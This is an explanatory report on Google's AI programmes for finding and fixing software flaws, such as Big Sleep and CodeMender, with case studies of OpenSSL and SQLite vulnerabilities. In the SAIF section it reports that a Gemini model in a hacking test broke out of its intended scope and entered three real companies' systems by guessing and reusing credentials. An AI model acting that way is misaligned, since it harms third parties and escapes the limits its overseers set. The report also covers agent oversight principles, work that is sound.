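# Big Sleep, CodeMender and Google's AI Security Programmes

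## Google's AI security programmes and what each one does

Google has built several AI systems that look for flaws in software and repair them, and since 2023 it has added guidance, funding and policy proposals. Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws. OSS-Fuzz is an automatic testing service for open-source code, to which Google has added language models. CodeMender is an AI agent that writes repairs. Google also has the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), the AI Cyber Defense Initiative and Sec-Gemini, an experimental model for security analysts.

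SAIF is guidance for protecting AI systems from attack, whereas the other programmes use AI to protect ordinary software and the organisations that run it. Of these, only Big Sleep, OSS-Fuzz and CodeMender work on finding and fixing software flaws. Sec-Gemini helps analysts understand threats, and the AI Cyber Defense Initiative is mostly advocacy, with some funding.

### From a crash to an installed patch

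*Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), the Google report that accompanied the AI Cyber Defense Initiative, describes new tests that Gemini, Google's family of language models, wrote for open-source projects. One test passed a file containing a single whitespace character to a function named plist_from_memory, and the program crashed because it tried to read one byte outside the memory meant for it. Programmers call this a memory-safety flaw. A flaw is a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to make the program do something it should not, such as giving up data or running the attacker's code. A vulnerability is also a zero-day for as long as the software's developers do not know about it, since no fix exists yet.

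The discovery came from fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing requires a fuzz target, a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the program, and in this case the language model wrote the target.

A crash still needs to be confirmed as a vulnerability. In one example from Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), the fuzz target caused the crash by releasing a block of memory too early, and the project under test was not at fault. Reporting that crash as a vulnerability would have been a false positive. Whoever checks a crash therefore looks for its root cause, which may be far from the line where the program stopped. For a serious flaw, the checker may also write a proof-of-concept exploit, code that shows in an isolated environment that the vulnerability can be used in an attack.

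Oliver Chang of Google reported the whitespace crash to the project on 27 November 2023, with the input that triggers it, and the project has since closed the issue. Such reports go to an open-source project's maintainers, often volunteers, who decide what goes into it. A disclosed vulnerability usually receives a public identifier called a CVE number, such as CVE-2024-9143 for a flaw that OSS-Fuzz found in the encryption library OpenSSL. Somebody then writes a patch, a change to the source code that repairs the flaw. The patch has been "upstreamed" once the maintainers accept it into the original project. It protects users only after they install the corrected version of the software, or of any product that contains a copy of it.

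### The programmes that find and fix flaws

Big Sleep grew out of an earlier project, Naptime, and in 2024 became a joint effort of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team that looks for zero-day vulnerabilities. Its harness (the prompts, tools and control code that turn a language model into an agent) lets the model browse source code, run test inputs and watch the result in a debugger. Google Project Zero (2024) announced Big Sleep's first real-world find, a memory-safety flaw in the database engine SQLite.

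Google has run OSS-Fuzz since 2016. In August 2023, its team began using language models to write fuzz targets for code that existing targets did not reach. By November 2024, the team had found 26 new vulnerabilities with AI-written and AI-improved targets, including one in OpenSSL.

Google DeepMind presented CodeMender, the last of these programmes, in October 2025 after six months of work. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes it as an agent that patches new vulnerabilities and rewrites existing code to rule out whole classes of them. Google began offering it to customers in preview in July 2026 (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*).

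### The Secure AI Framework

Google launched SAIF in June 2023 and followed it with a risk map and a risk assessment. Much of the framework extends ordinary security practice. In the first of the original summary's six core elements, Google asks organisations to apply their existing protections to AI, for example by adapting the defences they have long used against SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a field meant for data. Google lists the threats specific to AI as data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the model reads) and model evasion (shaping an input so that the model misjudges it).

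The risk map places such threats on a diagram of an AI system with four components: data, infrastructure, model and application. Google Cloud counts 15 common risks on it, and the map marks where each one occurs and which controls apply. One of SAIF's six core elements is related to the other half of Google's work, the use of AI for defence. In it, Google advises organisations to automate their defences, with AI or other tools, to keep pace with new threats. SAIF itself does not find or repair flaws in code.

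*How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), the post that introduced CodeMender on 6 October 2025, also announced SAIF 2.0. This version extends the original framework, which did not give enough guidance for agents that act as well as answer. It adds a map of the risks that agents bring and three principles. Specific people must be in charge of each agent, there must be firm limits on what it can do, and those people must be able to see what it is doing and planning.

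In a paper on secure agents, Google describes the technical side of these principles as a hybrid of deterministic controls and defences that rely on a model's reasoning. A fixed rule, such as a block on network access, holds even if the model misreads its situation, but nobody can write a rule for every situation in advance. A second model can judge the context, but it can be wrong.

The limits on an agent's powers failed during a test in May 2026. Sabin (2026) reported that September, in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that a Gemini model doing a hacking exercise for the evaluation firm Irregular had unintended internet access and entered the systems of three real companies that shared names with the fictional targets. It guessed passwords in one case and used publicly available credentials in the other two. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security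 engineering, said in a statement carried by Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, that the model had accessed "websites it thought were part of the test" and stopped in all three cases. She said Google had made sure the companies knew and had worked with its testing partner on changes.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is a voluntary questionnaire, based on the principles, for organisations that build agents. It covers whether an agent has its own identity, with credentials that give access only to the data and tools it needs, whether it keeps a clear record of its inputs, outputs and actions, and whether a human stays in the loop. Google does not collect the answers, so the questionnaire yields no figures on how many organisations follow these practices.

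Google has also shared part of the framework with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry alliance it helped launch for the safe implementation of AI systems. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025) promised the coalition SAIF data for its work on agents, cyber defence and the software supply chain, and that October Google donated the data behind the risk map. The principles also matter to Google's other programmes, since Big Sleep and CodeMender are agents. After praising Big Sleep, Walker discusses the need to guard such agents against rogue actions and keep them under human oversight.

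### The AI Cyber Defense Initiative

Venables and Hansen (2024) launched the initiative in *How AI can strengthen digital security* on 16 February 2024, just before the Munich Security Conference opened. Phil Venables was then Google Cloud's security chief, and Royal Hansen led engineering for privacy, safety and security. They started from the defender's dilemma, which is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed everywhere and all the time.

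In the accompanying report, Google traces the dilemma to three causes. First, the designers of the internet's core protocols focused on resilience and gave little thought to identity or authorisation. Second, software has since grown in layers that hide the complexity beneath them but don't reduce it. Third, attackers have advantages in resources, attention and information, because they can concentrate on one poorly defended target and keep a zero-day secret for years. More than 40% of the zero-days Google discovered in 2022 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities, which suggests that fixing one instance of a mistake often leaves similar ones unfixed.

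Google expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, mainly because every attacker already has some skill while tens of thousands of small organisations have almost none, so defenders gain more from a tool that supplies expertise. It also argues that AI could reveal flaws that only attackers and the richest security teams can find today. Google concedes that a system able to find vulnerabilities for defenders can find them for attackers too, and that the result could be an arms race that "merely projects the Defender's Dilemma deep into the future".

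Both answers depend on conditions the technology does not itself provide. An accounting firm with no IT staff benefits only if the protection is built into products it already uses, as Google itself recommends. Finding a bug favours the defender only if someone fixes it before an attacker finds it too. The report's one early figure on repair came from testing, in which Gemini fixed 15% of the bugs found by Google's sanitizers (tools that watch a running program for errors such as bad memory access). That amounted to hundreds of bugs.

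The report also outlines a pipeline that Google called a "digital immune system", in which AI systems would find vulnerabilities, propose code to patch them, test and deploy the patches, and learn from each new attack. Google said that complete self-healing networks did not yet exist and would take a long time to achieve. It described this goal of combining discovery with repair some 20 months before it announced CodeMender.

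Venables and Hansen announced $2 million in research grants and partnerships, supporting researchers at Chicago, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, among others, and a cohort of 17 security start-ups. They also extended a $15 million programme of university cybersecurity seminars to all of Europe and released Magika, a tool that identifies file types, as open source. By far the largest figure in the announcement was Google's spending of over $5 billion on European data centres between 2019 and 2024, most of which Google would presumably have spent anyway.

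Google's policy proposals were mainly requests to governments. It asked them to preserve companies' right to train models on public data, to share security datasets, and not to let users opt out of AI security functions. It also wanted critical infrastructure and public bodies to be free to buy AI-based defences, and rules on human oversight to vary with the risk. There is a security argument for each request. Several would also suit Google commercially, since it trains models on public data and sells cloud services to governments, so those probably deserve slightly less weight.

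SAIF and the initiative do different jobs, but Google's *Working together to address AI risks and opportunities at MSC* describes the initiative as building on SAIF. Google has continued to fund cybersecurity through its charitable arm, Google.org. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, put the total at more than $100 million, of which $36 million has gone to 35 clinics that give free help to over 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities. He does not mention the 2024 initiative by name, and it is hard to tell how much of the money follows from it.

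### Sec-Gemini

Burzstein and Tishchenko (2025), in *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model*, introduced a tool for security analysts, who spend much of their day working out what happened in an incident, who was behind it and which vulnerabilities matter most. Marianna Tishchenko, the product manager, told CyberScoop that this work can be "pretty time-consuming and manual and toilsome". Sec-Gemini v1 combined a Gemini model with near-real-time data from Google Threat Intelligence, Google's security subsidiary Mandiant, and OSV, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities. When asked about Salt Typhoon, for example, it could recognise the name as a hacking group's, describe the group and explain the vulnerabilities mentioned in the description. Google offered it free, on request, to selected organisations and researchers.

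In April 2025 Google reported that the model beat its rivals by at least 11% on CTI-MCQ, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about threats, and by at least 10.5% on CTI-Root Cause Mapping. In the second test, a model reads a description of a vulnerability and assigns it to a category in a standard list of software weaknesses. This is much easier than finding the root cause in source code, which the test's name might suggest. Some of the lead must have come from the data feeds, as Google itself said, so the scores do not measure the underlying model alone.

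In July 2025 Walker announced that Sec-Gemini would power automatic log analysis in Timesketch, Google's open-source tool for investigating incidents, but no second version seems to have followed. Google's newer security models have other names, and the emphasis has moved from explaining threats to finding and fixing flaws. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, presented a model that Google had trained to find, validate and patch vulnerabilities. By September, version 3.8 had replaced it as Google's most advanced cyber model. Neither announcement mentions Sec-Gemini. Gemini 4 Carbon followed in October 2026 and scored 88.2% on the vulnerability benchmark SEC-bench Pro. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that it went first to vetted defenders.

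### Google's case for automating repair

Kotsovinos and Flynn write in the October 2025 announcement that Big Sleep and OSS-Fuzz have shown that AI can find new zero-days in well-tested, widely used software. As these discoveries increase, they say, it will become "increasingly difficult for humans alone to keep up". Google built CodeMender to address this problem. It finds the root cause of a vulnerability and writes a patch, which other agents criticise before a person signs it off.

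The middle step is a forecast, and the announcement gives no figures for how many flaws await repair or how fast that number is growing. The forecast is still plausible. A year earlier, Google had divided the fuzzing workflow into five steps, from drafting a fuzz target to fixing what it finds. It reported that a language model could carry out the first four, but it had no results to report for the fifth, repair. Google also wrote that its results probably contained more vulnerabilities than the 26 it had reported, because it did not yet trust automatic triage without human review. So human attention was already a limit in 2024, though in confirming flaws rather than fixing them.

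When CodeMender launched, human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, and each project's maintainers then had to decide whether to accept it. An agent that writes patches speeds up repair if writing them is the slow part, but if checking and accepting them takes longer, it may just add to the maintainers' backlog.

Google has since stated the case more strongly. In July 2026 Popa and Flynn wrote that AI agents were already "finding vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them". In September Flynn argued that defenders gain an advantage by shortening the time between detecting a flaw and patching it, and promised "deployment-ready patches in minutes" instead of the weeks that manual repair takes.

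Popa and Flynn wrote in July 2026 that more than ten years of OSS-Fuzz results helped Google choose good vulnerabilities for training its new model, and that the Big Sleep team built one of the tests used to measure it. None of these announcements describes Big Sleep or OSS-Fuzz routinely passing its discoveries to CodeMender.

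## Case reports: how AI found flaws in OpenSSL and SQLite

OSS-Fuzz and Big Sleep use language models at different points in the search for a flaw. In OSS-Fuzz, the model only writes the fuzz target and an ordinary fuzzer does the searching, so the model doesn't need a hypothesis about any particular flaw. In Big Sleep, the model searches by reading source code, forming a hypothesis about what could go wrong, and building an input to test it, then revises its approach if the program doesn't behave as expected. Google has published a detailed case for each method, on an OpenSSL flaw found by OSS-Fuzz and an SQLite flaw found by Big Sleep.

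### How a model writes fuzz targets

Google's five-step fuzzing workflow runs as follows:

1. Draft a fuzz target.
2. Fix any errors that stop it from compiling.
3. Run it, and fix obvious mistakes that show up.
4. Run the corrected target for longer, and trace any crashes to their root cause.
5. Fix the vulnerabilities.

In August 2023 the model handled the first two steps. Its prompt contained a few fixed examples, and when a target failed to compile, the error messages were added to the next prompt. By January 2024 this approach had produced targets that reached new code in 160 projects, but Google could not get any working targets for many others, partly because a model makes up details when it has too little information about a project. Google therefore indexed the projects on OSS-Fuzz and added the relevant function definitions, type definitions and existing tests to each prompt. It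 also gave the model steps three and four, and feedback from those runs led to more working targets. The fifth step, automated patches for OSS-Fuzz reports, was still "soon to come" in November 2024.

By then the AI-written targets had increased coverage in 272 C and C++ projects, reaching more than 370,000 lines of code that no earlier target had. In one project coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The targets found 26 vulnerabilities, far fewer than the 11,000 or more that OSS-Fuzz had reported and helped fix in eight years. But finding even 26 is impressive because those projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

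One of the 26 was in cJSON, a library for reading and writing the JSON data format. An AI-written fuzz target found it in a function that already had a human-written target. Coverage records whether a line has run, but not with which values or settings. A line that divides one number by another can run millions of times without trouble and crash the first time the divisor is zero. For the same reason, some of the 370,000 newly covered lines may well contain flaws that the fuzzer did not trigger.

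### The OpenSSL flaw, CVE-2024-9143

The OpenSSL flaw was in its code for elliptic curve cryptography, which does its arithmetic in a finite number system called a field. For one family of curves, a polynomial whose coefficients are all 0 or 1 defines the field. This polynomial must not factor into smaller ones, so its constant term cannot be zero, since x would then divide it. Some of OpenSSL's low-level functions let a program supply the polynomial, and one with a zero constant term could make them read or write outside the bounds of an array.

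Google reported the flaw on 16 September 2024. It believes that the error had been there for about two decades and that no existing human-written fuzz target could have found it. Google's explanation is that new targets exercise code in new ways, but the advisory from OpenSSL (2024) suggests a more specific reason. The protocols OpenSSL's developers know of either pick a curve from a list of named ones or describe it in a format that cannot express the bad polynomial. Certificates use the same format, so a fuzzer that only feeds certificates to OpenSSL would never produce the input that causes the error. To find it, a fuzz target probably has to call the low-level functions directly with an arbitrary polynomial. A person could have written such a target, but apparently nobody had.

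The same restriction limits the danger. OpenSSL rated the severity Low because it thought few if any applications were likely to be vulnerable, though it could not easily rule out remote code execution in one that was. Red Hat's *Bug 2319236 (CVE-2024-9143)* (2024) also lists the severity as low. Google's announcement applies the word "critical" to the OpenSSL library, but a reader could easily mistake it for a rating of the flaw.

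Viktor Dukhovni developed the fix, which OpenSSL published on 16 October, 30 days after the report. OpenSSL put it in the source code but did not think the flaw serious enough for an immediate release, so most users had to wait for the next regular version. The advisory credits Google's tool, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, only with reporting the flaw.

Other AI systems have since found many more vulnerabilities in OpenSSL. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes AISLE, a group unconnected with Google's programmes, whose system discovered all twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced on 27 January 2026. AISLE also claims credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025. These discoveries make it less likely that Google's find was a fluke, and they mean that the AI-written fuzz targets of 2024 missed many vulnerabilities.

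### From Naptime to Big Sleep

In June 2024, Project Zero researchers Glazunov and Brand (2024) described Naptime, the forerunner of Big Sleep. They thought existing tests underestimated language models. One such test, Meta's CyberSecEval 2, gave a model the whole source file of a small program and asked for an input that would crash it. The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning or trying anything.

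Naptime lets the model work more like a human researcher, with the code browser and debugger that Big Sleep later used and Python to calculate exact inputs. When the model reports success, a separate controller checks whether the program really crashed, because a model can convincingly describe a flaw that doesn't exist. Glazunov and Brand had also hoped that a model would consider several hypotheses within one run, but this was very inefficient, so they started many independent runs instead.

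The Naptime researchers reported that scores rose up to twentyfold. On the tests of buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory), OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.05 in Meta's paper to a perfect 1.00. But the lower score came from a single attempt and the higher one from the best of twenty. With twenty attempts, the old prompt reached 0.20. The gains were smaller on the harder memory-corruption tests, once the researchers had removed an easy solution that Meta had not intended. Over twenty attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.58 with Naptime and 0.32 without it. On a single attempt, it scored slightly lower with Naptime (0.22) than without it (0.27). So on these tests, at least for this model, the benefit came from combining the tools with repeated attempts.

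Glazunov and Brand cautioned that every test program contains a bug, which the model always reaches the same way, whereas much of the work in real software is finding where to look. The Big Sleep team avoided part of this problem by using variant analysis, in which the agent starts from an earlier flaw or change and looks for a similar mistake elsewhere. Attackers do this by hand, and Google Project Zero saw them repeatedly exploit variants of flaws that developers had already patched.

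### The SQLite flaw of October 2024

For its first large trial on real software, the team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones. It gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the description and text of each remaining change and asked it to look for related problems still in the current code.

The successful run began with a change to how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables, which queries can use like ordinary tables but whose contents come from program code. The agent first adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed a module missing from this build of SQLite. It then searched the code for an available virtual table and chose generate_series, which produces a sequence of numbers. Its idea of the flaw was still vague, and the crash it eventually caused came from a slightly different bug than the one it was pursuing. Once it had the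 crash, it explained the cause clearly.

SQLite identifies columns by number and uses −1 as a special marker for a row's ID. A function called seriesBestIndex did not handle this marker correctly. It subtracted 1 from −1 and used the result, −2, as a position in an array, so it wrote to memory before the array's start, an error called a stack buffer underflow. The agent's build had debugging checks switched on, and one of them stopped the program. In release builds, which leave these checks out, the write would damage a pointer that the program uses a moment later, and an attacker could probably exploit this.

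The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. It had not yet appeared in an official release, so it never put users at risk.

Fuzzing had missed the SQLite flaw because the OSS-Fuzz target did not include generate_series, and another fuzz target contained an older version of the function, without the bug. The team then tried to find the flaw with AFL, a widely used fuzzer, but had not found it after 150 CPU-hours. That is only about six days on one processor core, and the team acknowledged that AFL is not well suited to SQL, since SQLite rejects most random text before processing it further. The team thought a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably have been at least as effective as Big Sleep. In both SQLite and OpenSSL, the flaw went unnoticed largely because nobody had run a suitable fuzzer on the right code in the right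 configuration. A language model wrote the missing fuzz target for OpenSSL and found the SQLite flaw without fuzzing.

Google still uses both AI agents and fuzzing. In *Stronger with every update* (2026), Google's Chrome security team describes agents that search the browser's code, but adds that fuzzing is still especially good at finding bugs caused by interactions between distant parts of a program.

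### Did Big Sleep foil an attack?

On 15 July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, previously known only to attackers. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

According to Google's later advisory, quoted in a post on Openwall's security mailing list (2025), SQLite mishandled queries that refer to more than 32,767 distinct columns while computing aggregates such as sums or counts. Above that limit, it cut off part of the number it used to track a column. By SQLite's own description, this could cause a read past the end of an array. SQLite released the fix, version 3.50.2, on 28 June, before Google said anything in public.

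Google called the flaw critical, but an attacker must first be able to run SQL commands of their choice on the database. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* therefore rates it Important rather than Critical. *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists scores of 9.8 out of ten (critical) on an older version of the standard severity scale and 7.2 (high) on the current one.

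The evidence for the attack is much thinner. A spokesperson quoted in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* said that Google's threat intelligence group had found signs of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not tell which vulnerability it was. The group passed its "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google Threat Intelligence, hinted at the method in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025), where she wrote that a human in Big Sleep's place would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand. Google declined to say who the attackers were or what the indicators were.

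SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused the publication's request for technical details. It adds that there seemed to be no reports of attackers exploiting SQLite flaws, and that the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, listed none. This is weak evidence against Google's claim, because the catalogue is incomplete and would not include an attack that Google had stopped in time.

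Google may have good reasons for withholding details, since they could reveal to attackers how it watches them. But outsiders can confirm only that the flaw was real and that SQLite fixed it. They have to take Google's word that attackers knew of this flaw and were about to use it. Even by Google's account, people noticed the preparations and gave Big Sleep its clues. The agent then used those clues to find the flaw quickly, which is a useful achievement but a much narrower one than foiling an attack.

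### How many flaws Big Sleep has found

In August 2025 Heather Adkins announced Big Sleep's first 20 reported vulnerabilities, in a statement carried by Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reports that the agent found and reproduced them without human intervention during a large-scale run. Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities* adds that a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them. Most of the flaws were in open-source software such as the image editor ImageMagick and the media library FFmpeg. Google withheld the details because the maintainers had not yet fixed the flaws. FFmpeg's developers later complained about Big Sleep's reports.

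That 20 seems to be the last total Google has announced for Big Sleep alone. Other companies' credits show that the work continued. In November 2025 Apple credited Big Sleep with finding five flaws in WebKit, the engine of its Safari browser (The Hacker News, 2025). Apple's *About the security content of Safari 26.2* lists a sixth, in an entry added in January 2026. These six may overlap with the original 20, so the two counts can't be reliably added together.

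It is harder to tell which vulnerabilities Big Sleep found in 2026. It has found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code, and in July 2026 Google wrote that Big Sleep and CodeMender now run every 24 hours on changes to Chrome's code. In May they kept more than 20 vulnerabilities out of the released browser, but that figure combines the two systems. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list updated to 3 November 2026, includes 14 reports about Apple's image-decoding software from 25 August alone. The list does not mark which reports came from Big Sleep, though a batch of that size might suggest automation. Joyce refers readers to a public issue tracker that, by design, lists only the Big Sleep vulnerabilities Google has disclosed.

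### Attempts, costs and failures

The OpenSSL and SQLite cases are good evidence that both methods can find real flaws in heavily tested code, though neither gives a success rate. The Big Sleep team described one successful run on SQLite, but not how many changes it gave the agent, how many runs found nothing or how much computing all the runs used. These numbers could considerably change how useful the method appears. In the Naptime tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score more than doubled with twenty attempts instead of one, and a method that finds a flaw once in twenty runs is far more useful to a small project than one that needs twenty thousand.

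The OSS-Fuzz results are similarly incomplete. Google gives the number of projects where coverage grew and the number of vulnerabilities it reported, but not what share of the AI-written fuzz targets worked or how many of their crashes were false positives. Google also doesn't say how many candidates the human expert rejected before Big Sleep's first 20 reports went to maintainers.

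## Deployment records: how CodeMender repairs code and which flaws reach it

People wrote the fixes for the OpenSSL and SQLite flaws. Google wants CodeMender to take over much of this work, and since July 2026 it has sent CodeMender some of the flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds. Google has not described a similar arrangement for the flaws that Big Sleep finds.

### From crash report to patch

CodeMender starts by looking for the root cause of a flaw. In the version that Popa and Flynn described in October 2025, the agent used Gemini Deep Think, Google's models for extended reasoning, and could follow the running program in a debugger and search its source code. Its tools also included static analysis, which examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which records what happens during a run. Another tool, an SMT solver, works out whether any values could satisfy a list of conditions, for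 example whether an index could exceed the length of its array.

One of Popa and Flynn's examples involved code that reads XML, a format in which elements nest inside one another. The crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, an overflow in memory the program had requested while running, but the mistake was in how the parser managed its stack of open elements. A parser normally adds an element to this stack at each opening tag and removes one at each closing tag. A length check at the point of the crash might have prevented that crash, but the stack would still have been wrong, and another file could have caused a problem elsewhere. CodeMender found the cause using the debugger's output and a code search, and its final patch changed only a few lines.

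In a second example, the patch was harder to write. The flaw concerned an object's lifetime, the period during which a program may safely use a piece of memory. CodeMender had to modify the project's own system for generating C code. A fix made only in the generated code would presumably have disappeared the next time someone ran the generator.

CodeMender then compiles the new code and runs tests, and it revises the patch if either fails. With differential testing, it can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. A critique tool, which is a language model, also compares the original and modified code to look for unintended changes in behaviour. In one case it found that a rewritten function no longer did the same job, and the agent corrected its work. CodeMender shows people only the patches that appear to fix the root cause, keep the program working and follow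 the project's style.

Some of these checks are much stronger than others. A compiler reliably rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of. The critique model can misjudge a change just as the model that wrote it can. In October 2025 Google's researchers therefore reviewed every patch before submitting it. Google has not published how many they rejected, which would be a good measure of how reliable the automatic checks are.

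By then Google had upstreamed 72 security fixes in six months, some to projects as large as 4.5 million lines. Those patches had passed the maintainers' review, so the figure is more informative than a count of patches written. But Google did not disclose how many patches it had submitted, how serious the flaws were, or how many of the 72 went to projects it runs itself. It doesn't seem to have published a newer count in the 14 months since. The technical papers that Popa and Flynn promised for "the coming months" don't seem to have appeared either. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026), a November paper on finding memory-safety flaws with small models, still cites the original blog post for CodeMender.

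### Preventive changes to libwebp

CodeMender can also change code that has no reported flaws. Google used it to add annotations to parts of libwebp, its widely used image library. In C, a pointer holds the address of a block of memory but not the block's size, so the compiler often cannot tell when a program will go past the end. The annotations supply the size, for example by naming the variable that holds it. With the -fbounds-safety option, the compiler then adds checks that stop the program if it tries to go outside the block.

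Adding these annotations by hand is tedious because each one can cause new compiler errors in other code that uses the same pointer. CodeMender fixes these errors and any test failures until the code builds and runs again.

Google chose libwebp partly because of CVE-2023-4863, a heap buffer overflow that attackers had used to break into iPhones without the owner tapping anything. Popa and Flynn claim that the annotations would have made this flaw, and most other buffer overflows in the annotated code, "unexploitable forever". That is plausible if it means that attackers could not have used the overflow to run their own code, since the program would have stopped first. They could still have made an app crash. The checks also exist only in copies of libwebp built with the option switched on, and many apps include their own copy. The checks don't deal with other memory-safety flaws, such as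 using a block of memory after releasing it.

Google has since used other agents to address flaws more thoroughly by rewriting C and C++ code in Rust, a language built to avoid memory errors. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that agents using the Argon model had replaced 32,000 lines of the video decoder libgav1 with Rust code that produced identical video. A rewrite of more than 800,000 lines for the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system was still undergoing audits and testing.

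### From OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender

In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced on 29 July that OSS-Fuzz now passes memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects directly to CodeMender. OSS-Fuzz sends the crash details and the relevant source code, and CodeMender explores several possible causes in parallel before it writes a patch. The system then tests the patch in an isolated environment, where it must compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functional tests. If the patch passes, the maintainers receive it with the vulnerability report. Google had left this repair work, the fifth step of its 2024 fuzzing workflow, for later.

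CodeMender is well suited to repairing crashes found by fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz already has an input that triggers each crash, so there is little doubt that something is wrong, and CodeMender can rerun that input to test its patch. Kilian and Ingram put OSS-Fuzz's false-positive rate near zero and contrast it with AI scanners, which often leave developers investigating flaws that don't exist. But passing this test doesn't show that a patch is correct, because a patch can stop a crash without repairing its root cause, as a length check might have done in the XML example.

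Google checks each project's guidelines first and sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code. Other eligible projects receive patches by default and can opt out by changing their OSS-Fuzz configuration. During the beta phase, Google engineers review each proposed patch, which Kilian and Ingram describe as a temporary measure. Once this review ends, the maintainers will presumably be the first people to read the patches. Google hasn't set an end date for the review or said how many patches maintainers would have to accept first. It also hasn't reported how many patches it has sent.

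The OpenSSL flaw of 2024 would apparently have qualified, since it was a memory-safety flaw in C code and OSS-Fuzz found it. OSS-Fuzz missed the first SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found, so it had no crash to pass on and that flaw would not have qualified.

### What happens to Big Sleep's findings

Google does not seem to have published any account of Big Sleep automatically passing its findings to CodeMender. It has described looser links. Popa and Flynn gave Big Sleep's success as one reason for building CodeMender, and Big Sleep's team later built a test for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model that CodeMender uses. In March 2026, Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* that the two tools had helped protect Google's own systems and had shown that AI can find and fix flaws in software as complex as Chrome. Their description fits two tools working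 separately as well as it fits Big Sleep finding flaws for CodeMender to fix.

The most detailed record covers V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), Big Sleep has run there automatically since April 2026. Once a day it reviews new code changes and writes a proof-of-concept test case for any bug it finds. Its reports go to ClusterFuzz, Google's system for running fuzzers and sorting crashes, which files them in Chrome's issue tracker. Between April and September, Big Sleep produced 441 reports, 95 of them labelled "vulnerability". After excluding duplicates, intended behaviour and reports that led to no fix, Groß counted 45 vulnerabilities.

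So developers act on Big Sleep's findings in V8, and AI may well write many of the patches. Google's Chrome security team wrote in July 2026 that language models were drafting candidate fixes for most of the browser's vulnerabilities. One agent proposes several fixes, a critic agent picks the best, and the two revise it together. Other agents write tests, which a developer examines along with the fix. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs across Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. But the team does not identify the fixing agent as CodeMender. It mentions CodeMender only as helping Big Sleep detect flaws during daily checks on new code.

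Google may still have an undisclosed automatic link between Big Sleep and CodeMender. ClusterFuzz also runs the fuzzers for OSS-Fuzz, so connecting them would probably not be difficult. In autumn 2025, however, outside projects could not count on receiving a fix with a report. About three weeks after CodeMender's launch, FFmpeg's maintainers publicly criticised Google over a Big Sleep report. It's FOSS reported that they objected to large companies finding flaws in volunteers' code without providing fixes.

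### Systems that both find and fix

Like Big Sleep, CodeMender now finds flaws, and it also fixes them. In the preview that Gerstenhaber and Viernickel announced on 21 July 2026, it scans a customer's code, then writes an exploit and runs it in a sandbox that the customer manages, to check that an attacker could really use the flaw. It then writes and tests a patch, which a developer must approve. CodeMender works with C, C++, Go, Java, Python, Ruby, Rust and TypeScript. It looks for memory errors, web security flaws and cryptographic flaws, a much wider range than the crashes it receives from OSS-Fuzz.

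Customers can skip the scan and import a list of vulnerabilities from another tool, according to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*. The agent runs on Google's servers. A program on the customer's machine carries out the agent's commands and sends it only the files or fragments it needs, never the whole repository. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel promise "zero retention of source code data", which is hard to reconcile with Google Cloud's documented policy of keeping session data, including code snippets, for up to seven days so that users can resume interrupted scans. Customers can delete this data sooner.

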